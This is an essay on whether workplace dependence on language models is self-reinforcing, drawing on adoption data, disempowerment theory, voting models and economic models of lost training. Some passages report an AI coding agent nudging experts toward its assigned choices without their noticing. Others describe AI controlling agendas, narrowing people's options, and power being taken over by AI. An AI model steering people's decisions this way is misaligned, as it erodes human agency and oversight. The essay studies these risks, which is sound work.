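# Is reliance on language models at work becoming self-reinforcing? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

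## What self-reinforcing dependence is and how much work AI now does

Large language models are programs that write text and computer code on request. Since the public launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, employers have given them a growing share of office work, programming and customer service. This dependence would be self-reinforcing if each task given to AI made it harder to return work to people, and that difficulty led employers to give AI more. Ordinary pressures, such as a shortage of skilled staff, annoyed customers or a change in the law, may stop this cycle.

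A hypothetical small law firm starts using a language model to write the first draft of every contract, which a senior lawyer then corrects. The drafts are decent and cheap, so the firm stops hiring the junior lawyers who used to write them. Nothing goes wrong for a while. But junior lawyers learned to spot bad clauses largely by writing them and having them corrected, and nobody at the firm does that any more. When the last senior lawyer retires fifteen years later, the firm is still using the model's drafts but has nobody who can tell whether they are any good.

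In the first year, the partners practiced *delegation*, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle, with or without human review. By the end, the firm had reached *dependence*, which means that its work would stop, slow down or get worse if someone withdrew the AI system. A firm can delegate a lot and depend on the model rather little if, for example, it delegates all its drafts but keeps lawyers who could write them tomorrow.

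A *ratchet* is a process in which each step makes it harder to go back, and so makes the next step more likely. In the first year, *human re-entry* (people taking back work that had gone to AI) takes the law firm almost no effort, since a senior lawyer can write the draft. By the fifteenth year, the firm has to hire experienced lawyers from outside, assuming that some other firm has trained them. Lawyers who stop drafting may lose the skill, which is *deskilling*. Newcomers may never acquire it because the model did the work they would have learned from, which is *never-skilling*. A manual would not replace the missing skill, because much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which comes from practice and from working beside experts and is hard to write down. The firm may also have built its files and procedures around one company's model. It then faces a *switching cost*, what a customer must spend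 or lose to change supplier. This ties the firm to that supplier, though not necessarily to AI as such.

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. Some feared that they were becoming less able to supervise Claude's work.

### Why rising use does not prove a ratchet

Suppose the law firm delegates drafting in 2024, legal research in 2025 and routine negotiation in 2026. This pattern alone doesn't show that each step made it harder to go back. The models improved each year, so a firm that could have returned to human lawyers at any time, free of charge, would have delegated the same work.

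This rival explanation is a strong one, because the models got better by a great deal. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects that clients had paid for. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out many steps on their own, attempt each project, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, and about 21% for two other leading models. The top score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. It would be strange if employers had *not* delegated more over that stretch. (The index measures what agents can do, and a firm may use far less than that. Even the best agent still fell short on more than half of the projects.)

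Growth in AI use that doesn't come from better models isn't necessarily self-reinforcing either. The Decoder, a news site, reported on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software for the user. The tool had worked for steadily longer stretches without interruption, which Anthropic attributed partly to a better product and partly to users trusting it more and giving it harder tasks. Users who trust the tool more will delegate more, but they can stop at any time without difficulty if they still have their old skills.

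Evidence for a ratchet therefore has to meet three tests.

1. Has going back become slower or dearer since delegation began? For the law firm, this means comparing the months and money it would take to produce contracts by hand, to the old standard, in the first year and in the fifteenth.
2. Does that added cost, apart from better AI, make further delegation likelier? If every model had stopped improving in the fifth year, would the firm still have handed over the next task, simply because it no longer had the people?
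3. Do corrective forces fail to undo it? Scarce lawyers command higher pay, which may draw more people into training. Clients may insist on a human signature.

Many economic decisions pass only the first test, because they are expensive to reverse but do not lead to further dependence. The second test is hard to apply because AI has kept improving, which could also lead firms to delegate more. The best available substitute for holding AI constant is probably to compare firms that have access to the same models but different numbers of trained staff, and see whether those with fewer delegate faster. The third test is partly about time, since pay can rise within a year but a competent lawyer takes many years to train. A process may also pass the first two tests and then stop at a *steady state*, a condition in which a system settles and stays. The law firm might go from ten juniors to two and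 stay there for decades, which would be a real loss of training places but not a continuing decline towards zero.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

If reliance on AI is self-reinforcing, the consequences may go well beyond the quality of contracts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. It argues that institutions serve people for two reasons: people steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's labour and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always had this need. Once machines do the work more cheaply, the second reason weakens, and this also weakens much of the first. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has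 less reason to heed its citizens, and a worker whom software can replace has little to gain from a strike. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies that keep close human oversight lose business to companies that do not, and the winners can spend their money on changing policy and public opinion. The paper argues that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

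*Anticipatory disinvestment*, a part of this argument that bears directly on the law firm, means spending less on human skills because people expect AI to make them unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues describe a cycle in which employers cut training because of this expectation, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes the move to AI more likely and more necessary. The expectation is enough to start the cycle, even if it is wrong. In that case, the employer ends up without trained staff or an AI that can do their work.

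People do expect AI to take on more work, but how much depends on whom one asks. In a survey for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that close to six in ten of some 9,700 users expected AI to be capable of a larger share of their work tasks within a year. Over a third expected it to be capable of most or nearly all of them. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% had computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment. Executives expect much less change. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who predicted on average that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. A forecast that small gives the average firm little reason to close its training scheme, although the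 average can hide a few firms that plan drastic cuts.

### Use by individuals

Estimates of how much work AI does vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. A person may use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge, and a firm may buy a tool that few of its staff use. It is unclear in either case whether anyone checks the output.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve economist's comparison of three surveys, reports that about 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21% of US workers told the Pew Research Center around the same time that AI does at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. The difference in wording probably explains a good part of the gap. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email uses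 AI for work, but may not feel that AI does any of the work.

Using AI in place of a paid person was even rarer, at least in private life. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) cites a Census Bureau household survey from June 2025, in which 20.9% of respondents reported using AI as an assistant on work projects and 4.5% instead of hiring someone. Regular use also doesn't imply heavy use. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

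### Adoption by firms

The best baseline for firms in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is nationally representative and goes out every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The new question caused that jump, so plotting the whole series as a single line would show a burst of adoption that never happened.

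Under the broader wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census figures reproduced by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording then changed again because an executive order required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026) describes the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and prints the old and new questions side by side. The new term does not seem to have confused many respondents, since the first two results after the change were 24.2% and, for the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0%.

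So firm adoption grew by less than half in a year when the top score on the Remote Labor Index grew sixteenfold. It also grew roughly as firms had planned. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The rate at the end of June was 21.7%. None of this looks like a runaway process, but dependence could still be reinforcing itself within firms that already use AI, even while adoption spreads slowly to new firms.

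Other surveys of firms put adoption much higher, at 69% in the executives' survey and about 78% in an Atlanta Fed survey. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains most of the difference by how firms are counted. The Census Bureau counts a landscaper with ten staff and a bank with 40,000 as one firm each, whereas the Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount, so one executive's yes counts for the firm's whole workforce. In transaction data from Ramp, a corporate card company, 55.9% of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to Benaich (2026) in *AI adoption in 2026*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates this result as more than half of all businesses, although the sample covers only Ramp's users.

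How deeply firms use AI matters more for self-reinforcing dependence than how many firms use it. The most detailed evidence on depth is in a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Around the start of 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% did. Those sectors employ many people in *AI-exposed occupations*, meaning jobs with many tasks that language models can do or speed up, as scored by a published index. But 57% of adopters used AI in three functions or fewer, 66% used it solely to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment.

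In the same paper, however, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it were more likely to report job cuts. After the researchers controlled for those two factors, individual workers' use of AI had no significant link to headcount. This is a correlation, and struggling firms may be reorganising around AI and cutting jobs at the same time. Still, it is a reason to look for dependence in firms that have reorganised around AI more than in firms where employees just use a chatbot. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives similar evidence. People at 58 companies that use Claude often found AI most valuable when roles were reorganised around it. They said their companies had made few layoffs but reduced hiring, as the imaginary law firm did at first.

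### Work without human review

The Census Bureau does not ask whether anyone checks what the AI produces. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies' usage records, which do not show what customers do with the output.

Businesses can connect their own software directly to a model, without a chat window. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through this connection as automation, compared with about 50% of use in its chat product. Anthropic (2026) found that, by March 2026, coding tasks were continuing to move from the chat window into these automated workflows. People may still review automated output. A programmer may read every line the model returns, while a chat user may paste an answer into a report without reading it.

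How much work people hand over also depends on the product they use. Anthropic compared blog posts and articles produced in its chat and office products with those produced in Claude Code. The median chat or office conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose the strongest model, but a gap in autonomy remained when the researchers compared sessions that ran on the same model. Delegation can therefore deepen without any change in the model, which matters for the second test.

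People who use coding agents still make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that, in the average session, the user made about 70% of these decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. New users let the agent act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software vendor Cosmic. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving each step, they watch for problems, which is still a form of review but works only if they can recognise a problem.

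Anthropic, which has arranged its work around AI more thoroughly than almost any other employer, found early that some employees could not read everything their AI agents produced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The paper also estimates how long an employee would need to read a week of output from their own agents. The software blogger Lorin Hochstein, in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), gives the estimates as 12 hours for marketing and communications, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, the last of which exceeds the 168 hours in a week. Engineers can run automatic tests on code they have not read, so unread work is not necessarily unchecked, but they cannot check everything by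 eye. Staff have responded by building monitoring tools and by setting one agent to review another.

Anthropic has been hiring juniors for a smaller share of its technical jobs, and its hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work alone. Hochstein predicts that if the whole industry does this, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Anthropic's experience cannot yet confirm this. As long as other companies keep training engineers, Anthropic can hire the ones it did not train, and going back stays easy.

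## When dependence costs people power

Even if employers could never return to human work, people wouldn't necessarily have lost power. They might only have become dependent on one more thing. A hospital would stop within hours if it lost all its electricity, but electricity doesn't control the hospital. A patient with a burst appendix depends on a surgeon more completely than most companies depend on a language model, and is usually glad of the help.

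In *human empowerment in an ai society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disempowerment includes any loss of people's causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future course of the systems they live in. Dependence causes such a loss only in combination with something else, and there are five plausible candidates: people have no workable way to return to working without the models, they have no other supplier, nobody can judge the output, they have lost their bargaining power, or they have handed over decisions as well as labour.

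### Testing the candidates on ordinary cases

A city can't go back from electricity to gas lamps, but its residents still control the electric company through regulators and elected governments. Being unable to go back therefore doesn't take power away from people by itself, although it can make other losses permanent.

People lose some power when they have only one supplier. A household with a single electricity company must pay whatever that company charges, which is why governments regulate such prices. The company's owners hold this power, but a regulator or competitor can take it from them, as long as someone can tell good service from bad.

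A choice of hospitals would be of little use to patients if nobody could tell good surgery from bad. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and hospitals, licensing boards and courts act on their opinion. Similarly, a law firm whose last senior lawyer has retired can't judge its own contracts, but its clients can still take them to another firm. The danger is greater when a whole profession loses the ability to judge. In a model from MIT, very accurate AI gives individuals less reason to learn, and so erodes the shared knowledge that their learning used to build.

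British coal mining shows how much bargaining power can matter. In early 1974 a miners' dispute put much of British industry on a three-day week, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over it and lost office. Ten years later the government had stockpiled coal and burned more oil in power stations, and a year-long miners' strike failed. Britain needed electricity just as badly in 1984, but its supply no longer depended so immediately on the miners. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues similarly that strikes and civil disobedience might fail after a coup because AI workers could replace the people who took part.

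Delegating work is very different from delegating decisions. A surgeon performs an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that AI is democratically legitimate only if the decisions it shapes stay under identifiable human authority and people can contest them. In office work, labour and decisions are hard to separate. Drafting a contract involves dozens of small decisions about who bears which risk, whether a lawyer or a model drafts it.

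People lose power through dependence when someone or something else makes decisions that matter to them and they can't correct those decisions. This may be because nobody can tell that a decision is bad, or because the people who can tell have no leverage. If there is no other supplier, they can't use the threat of switching as leverage, and if they can't go back to doing without the supplier, the loss of power lasts. Relying on electricity doesn't fit this description, because electricity doesn't make decisions, nor does relying on surgeons, because patients can refuse surgery and other surgeons can testify against a bad surgeon.

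### Why institutions answer to people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have leverage over institutions that need their labour. They compare a state that lives on AI profits to a *rentier state*, one funded mainly by income from a natural resource such as oil. A government that needs its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, which usually means educating them and granting some of their demands. A government funded by oil can pay its police and buy off discontent without asking much of its citizens, and if teachers and shopkeepers stop work in protest, it still receives the oil money.

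The analogy may even understate the danger. Oil states still need human soldiers, clerks and oil workers, any of whom can refuse an order, but AI might eventually do those jobs too. Norway, however, earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had a parliament, independent courts and strong unions before it found oil. This suggests that a government's source of income does most harm where institutions are already weak, and that building them before the money arrives helps. But Norway's state still runs on human labour, so its example can't show whether strong institutions would be enough if AI did that work.

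Much less of this applies to a firm that only needs AI to write its code. Its programmers lose leverage, but they can still vote and look for other work, and the firm still needs managers, salespeople and customers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about firms that can work without people. A firm that can't work without AI may still need people, and it could rely on AI for every line of code while employing more staff than before.

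The argument would start to apply if so many employers needed fewer people that displaced workers could not find other jobs. Customers would then have less influence too, since most of them rely on wages for the money they spend.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US research organisation, propose a way to measure this kind of loss. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever the others want. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

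Suppose five people run a company and decide by majority. Any three who agree will win, and there are ten ways to pick three of them, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The company then gives some of the seats to AI systems.

| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
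| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI seat causes the largest drop, removing six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but only one all-human coalition remains, so the three people must be unanimous to act without an AI system's vote. With three AI seats, none remains, and people can't pass anything unless at least one AI system votes with them.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route *AI enfranchisement*. In another route, *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in the decision. If the company automates its finances and cuts the board from five people to three, the smallest coalition that can decide falls from any three members to any two. Every coalition is still made up only of humans, but the two people cut from the board no longer have any say.

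Counting seats can mislead because it treats each AI system as an independent voter. If two AI systems always vote as the human chair tells them to, the chair controls three of the five votes and runs the company alone. The other two people have lost their power to the chair, who holds it through the AI systems.

The model also has a formal end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A test for whether AI is in charge must also consider who belongs to that coalition, because five people who can act only unanimously also have just one minimal coalition, all five of them. Power may also become entrenched before that point. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), a mathematical paper on voting rules, proves that dictatorship is self-maintaining under certain assumptions, which means roughly that a vote held under the rule would not replace it.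 The same holds when three members decide by majority among themselves and nobody else's vote counts. If those three were AI systems, people could be permanently excluded from decisions even if the systems sometimes disagreed with one another.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to take power back from AI systems. People might no longer have the skills, removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex, and the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back. Lost skills and high costs could also keep an ordinary law firm dependent on AI, but the firm would need an AI system's consent only if that system already controlled its decisions.

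Most workplaces don't vote, so it isn't obvious how to count their coalitions. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret, because people should override a better system less often. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a more direct test, in which organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To be able to do so, they need to keep the necessary expertise.

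### Power without a seat

The remaining route in the RAND model is *agenda control*, in which an AI system shapes the options that reach the decision-makers. It can do this without having a seat among them. Suppose five partners in a law firm must choose how to use the money they saved on drafting. They disagree about whether to train juniors, cut fees or raise their own pay.

- Two partners prefer training, then lower fees, then higher pay.
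- Two prefer lower fees, then higher pay, then training.
- One prefers higher pay, then training, then lower fees.

They ask an AI assistant to narrow the list to the two best options. If it picks training and lower fees, training wins by three votes to two. If it picks lower fees and higher pay, lower fees win by four to one. If it picks higher pay and training, higher pay wins by three to two. The assistant can therefore bring about any of the three results by choosing which option to leave out, even though everyone votes honestly. Counting seats would not reveal this influence, because humans still hold all five seats and there are still ten all-human minimal coalitions.

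An AI assistant can reduce people's power without having a hidden motive. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a simulation in which an AI system suggests the action it considers most valuable to a person and slightly changes that action's value. The system ends up removing every option except those most likely to win the person's approval. This is a toy model, and the result probably depends heavily on the assumption that the system can change the value of the options. The paper proposes making AI systems calculate people's future agency and penalise choices that would reduce it.

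Better evidence comes from a randomized trial with experts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend either rolling out a policy or discontinuing it. The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The specialists, who didn't know about the coin flip, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

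In an exploratory analysis, those four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the recommendation itself, but that shifted the result by only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. So most of its influence seems to have come through earlier technical choices. This resembles agenda control, but is milder because the other option was still available.

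Few of the specialists acknowledged this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If a company asked staff like these whether people were still making the decisions, many would sincerely say yes.

### The case that dependence frees people

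Boudreaux himself gives the best recent statement of the opposing view. In the RAND interview, he says that his own agency has grown with AI in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could. He would lose that ability without AI, so he depends on it, but he is also freer than he was before. People have depended on calculators and satellite navigation in a similar way for years.

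The trial gives this view some support. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Making far fewer errors is arguably worth being nudged towards one of two reasonable options.

One reply is that people can't weigh up this deal properly if they don't notice the nudge. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers create a false sense of certainty when they come without the reasoning or any sign of doubt. A deal that is good for each analyst may also be bad for everyone together. If many teams use the same model, they may agree simply because its preferences influence them all in the same way. IT之家 reported that the trial's researchers warned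 of such a false consensus. A choice between several suppliers would not help much if their models leaned the same way.

Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before he asks the model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. This precaution may not be enough. In the trial, specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Neither research experience nor distrust of AI reliably protected them.

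## Models in which lost training feeds itself or corrects itself

The imaginary law firm stopped hiring juniors and, fifteen years later, had nobody left who could judge a contract. A real firm might change course much sooner. As its senior lawyers left, work would pile up and experienced replacements would be hard to find, so the firm would have reason to train a few juniors again. Whether lost training feeds itself or corrects itself depends largely on how firms and workers respond to that shortage. Economists have built several models of this, which reach different answers mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

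### A hiring freeze that ends by itself

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, study firms that have a fixed number of tasks to complete and divide them between seniors and juniors. A senior gets through more tasks than a junior. Juniors learn by doing tasks, and some of them qualify as seniors each period:

next period's seniors = (1 − d_h) × seniors + (1 − d_l) × q × juniors

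Here d_h and d_l are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each period, and q is the chance that a working junior qualifies. Firms employ the seniors they have and hire just enough juniors to do the remaining work.

The model reaches a steady state when newly qualified seniors exactly replace the ones who leave. This happens when the number of juniors per senior equals d_h ÷ (q × (1 − d_l)). Productivity isn't in that formula, so if AI only makes everyone faster, firms end up smaller but with the same mix of juniors and seniors. AI changes the mix permanently only if it helps juniors learn faster, which raises q.

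Suppose a firm has 300 tasks per period. A senior does two and a junior does one. Every period, 20% of each group leave, and a quarter of the remaining juniors become seniors. The firm settles at 100 seniors and 100 juniors, with 20 new seniors replacing the 20 who leave. AI then doubles everyone's output. In the long run the firm needs only 50 of each, but it still has 100 seniors, who can now do 400 tasks without any juniors.

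| Period | Seniors available | Tasks they can do | Juniors employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 320 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 | 22 |
| 4 | 56 | 222 | 39 |
| 5 | 52 | 209 | 46 |

The number of juniors then rises slowly towards 50. The recovery doesn't have to be planned, because seniors leave some work undone when they go and the firm hires juniors to do it.

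The recovery comes too late for people who wanted to start in the first two periods, when there were no junior jobs. Friebel and colleagues call such a group a "lost cohort". In a version of their model where seniors and juniors complement each other, the few juniors hired during a freeze benefit, because seniors are scarce and well paid by the time those juniors qualify.

The recovery is smooth in this example because a senior does only twice as much as a junior. With the same rates of leaving and learning, hiring would overshoot if a senior did more than four times as much. If AI tripled seniors' output to six tasks without helping juniors, the firm would employ no juniors for four periods, then 54, 38, 45 and 42 in the next four, gradually approaching 43. By the fifth period it would have too few seniors and need six juniors to replace the work of each missing senior. This large intake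 would later produce more seniors than the firm needed, so it would cut junior hiring again. If juniors learn fast enough and the gap in output is wide enough, firms alternate indefinitely between hiring no juniors and hiring many.

If AI instead helped juniors learn faster, doubling the original firm's q to one half without changing output, the firm would settle at 120 seniors and 60 juniors. It would have fewer training places than before, but it would also need fewer, because each one would produce more seniors.

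These results assume that the amount of work stays fixed. If clients responded to lower prices by ordering 600 tasks, the firm would keep all 100 juniors. Friebel and colleagues find that junior hiring can rise immediately if lower prices attract enough new business, although a glut of seniors and a hiring freeze may follow. The worked example also assumes that idle seniors stay available. If they left the profession after one period without work, junior numbers would be 0, 30, 42 and 47, so the freeze would be half as long.

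The example also has AI improve only once, whereas real models keep getting better. Suppose the firm starts with 100 of each and everyone's output rises by 10% every period. It settles at about 55 juniors per 100 seniors, and both groups shrink by about 9% a period. At 25% a period, the 80% of seniors who stay can do everything that all of them did before, so departures never create an opening. Junior numbers fall to 40, 16, 6 and 3, and go on falling towards zero. (Growth in demand offsets this. If clients ordered 25% more work each period, the firm would keep 100 juniors.)

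That decline would end when AI stopped improving, because seniors would keep leaving and the firm would need juniors again. It therefore fails the second test, which is whether the loss of trained people causes further delegation when AI stays the same. In hiring data, however, the decline would look just like a ratchet.

The model can hardly produce a ratchet, though, because a junior's chance of qualifying doesn't depend on having seniors to learn from. Even a firm with no seniors could rebuild in the model. In the overshooting example, the firm takes on 54 juniors when it has only 41 seniors left, and a real firm might struggle to train them all. If juniors learned more slowly when seniors were scarce, the recovery would take longer, and after a long enough freeze it might not happen.

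### Why employers train anyone

A firm could avoid the shortage by hiring juniors before it needs them. In the main version of the model it has no reason to, because it can always hire trained seniors from other firms. Friebel and colleagues also tried a version in which seniors are more productive at the firm that trained them than seniors hired from outside. Even then, firms hire no extra juniors, because the benefit of having another senior later is smaller than the junior's wage now.

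The economist Gary Becker identified a further problem for real employers. If a firm pays to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, a rival can hire the trainee away. As Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, firms get around this by having juniors bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. If AI reviews contracts for almost nothing, the firm loses that income and much of its reason to train anyone.

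Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when apprenticeships can survive this. AI makes a novice's simple work less valuable, but it may also make a trained expert more valuable, which gives apprentices more reason to stay and finish. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that the result is "a race between the two". It depends on what the model calls the *expertise leverage ratio*, which compares the value of a trained person using AI with what AI can produce alone. Above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, apprenticeships always remain at least as profitable for the employer as they were before AI. So if AI alone does $100 worth of work, a trained person with AI has to produce more than $272 worth. Below that ratio, training gets shorter because the employer has less knowledge left to sell, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships altogether. (The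 later version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, but the threshold is the same.)

By this reasoning, apprenticeships are in more danger the less an expert adds to what AI can do alone. Where experts add least, losing them might also matter least, unless someone still has to check the AI's work.

### Full employment with weaker teachers

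Training can get worse even if no junior loses a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. By doing routine work for an expert, novices pick up the expert's tacit knowledge and become exactly as skilled as the expert. The economy grows because the best experts each teach more than one novice, which spreads their methods.

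Novices would pay to learn from the best, but they have no savings. They also can't borrow, because a lender can't verify or repossess tacit knowledge. All they can offer in exchange is their labour, at a wage that can't fall below zero. AI that does entry-level work reduces the value of that labour.

With the values Ide uses for illustration, each working expert needs 1.7 novices. If there are 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts employ all the novices, and the other experts produce nothing. When AI takes over some routine tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices. The best 59 experts then employ about 71 novices, and the other 29 novices find work with 24 experts who previously weren't good enough to hire anyone.

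All 100 novices still have jobs, so employment statistics show no change. Output rises by about 68%, since machines do the automated tasks better and more experts are working. But 29 novices now learn from weaker experts, and will pass on what they learn to the next generation. The economy's long-run growth factor is the number of novices per expert raised to the power θ, where θ measures how common exceptionally skilled experts are. With θ at 0.5, growth per generation falls from about 30% to about 10%. Three generations later, the economy produces slightly less than it would have without the automation. If each expert needed only one novice, growth would stop.

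In the model, the best experts have little reason to prevent this loss of training. They already pay novices nothing, and because a wage can't go below zero, they can't charge novices for the extra value of their teaching. They therefore compare only a novice's routine work with a machine's, and choose the machine. As a result, automation can make society worse off overall if people give enough weight to future income.

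Ide also describes an opposing *scale effect*. If AI saves experts time on supervision, the best ones can run more projects at once and so take on more novices in total. In the example above, an expert who needs 1.2 novices per project has to run about 1.4 projects to keep teaching 1.7 novices, which requires AI to cut supervision time per project by about 29%. If AI cuts it by more than that, more novices work with the best experts than before, and growth speeds up.

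Ide thinks the loss of places has outweighed the scale effect so far, perhaps because AI has saved experts little time. This judgement relies on studies of earlier AI models and could change as AI improves. But better AI may not help if the novices' remaining tasks take up most of an expert's attention, because even excellent AI would then free very little of it. The effect also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Some routine work involves no real contact with the expert, so novices lose no training when it is automated.

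In Ide's model, the damage accumulates because weaker experts train weaker successors. It doesn't cause more automation, because the share of tasks that machines can do is set outside the model. If experts went back to the old division of work, growth would return to its old rate, but the economy would not recover the output it had lost. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about training, but the process it describes is not a ratchet in the strict sense.

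### Advice that removes the reason to learn

In the MIT model from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), shared knowledge can keep declining even if AI stays the same. The model assumes that people need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. A lawyer, for example, needs *general knowledge* of how courts treat a certain kind of clause, which the whole profession shares and which goes out of date as the law changes. The lawyer also needs *context-specific knowledge* of what a particular client needs, which in this model is worthless without general knowledge.

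A lawyer who works hard on a case learns about the client and also adds a little to what the profession knows. The client pays only for the first, so the profession's general knowledge is mostly a by-product of lawyers' efforts to help their own clients.

AI advice about the client's situation replaces part of that effort. Each lawyer makes a sensible choice, and at first clients do better as well. But because everyone works less on their cases, the profession gains less new general knowledge while its old knowledge keeps going out of date. With less general knowledge to build on, understanding a client in detail is worth less, so lawyers put in even less effort.

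Whether this loop can eliminate general knowledge depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The threshold is an elasticity of four, which means that a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by roughly 4%. Below this threshold, more accurate AI lowers the level of general knowledge, but any stock above zero still recovers to a positive steady state. Above it, there are two stable steady states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. A *tipping point* lies between them, and the stock grows if it starts slightly above that point and shrinks if it starts slightly below.

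Suppose, with invented numbers, that general knowledge can hold steady at 80 on a scale of 100 and that the tipping point is 40. If a setback cuts knowledge to 50, people still find it worthwhile to learn, and knowledge climbs back to 80. If it falls to 35, they put in too little effort to replace what goes out of date, and knowledge eventually falls to zero. More accurate AI lowers the steady level and raises the tipping point, perhaps to 65 and 55. At some threshold of accuracy the two levels merge and disappear, and beyond it general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. A small improvement in AI near that threshold can therefore cause a very large loss of knowledge in the long run.

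This comes closest to a real ratchet. Making AI less accurate again would lower the tipping point, but wouldn't by itself restore the stock of general knowledge. Once that stock has fallen below what the tipping point would be without AI advice, even a complete ban on such advice can't bring it back. In the end state, the AI's advice about people's situations has become useless too, so they can't live comfortably by letting it think for them.

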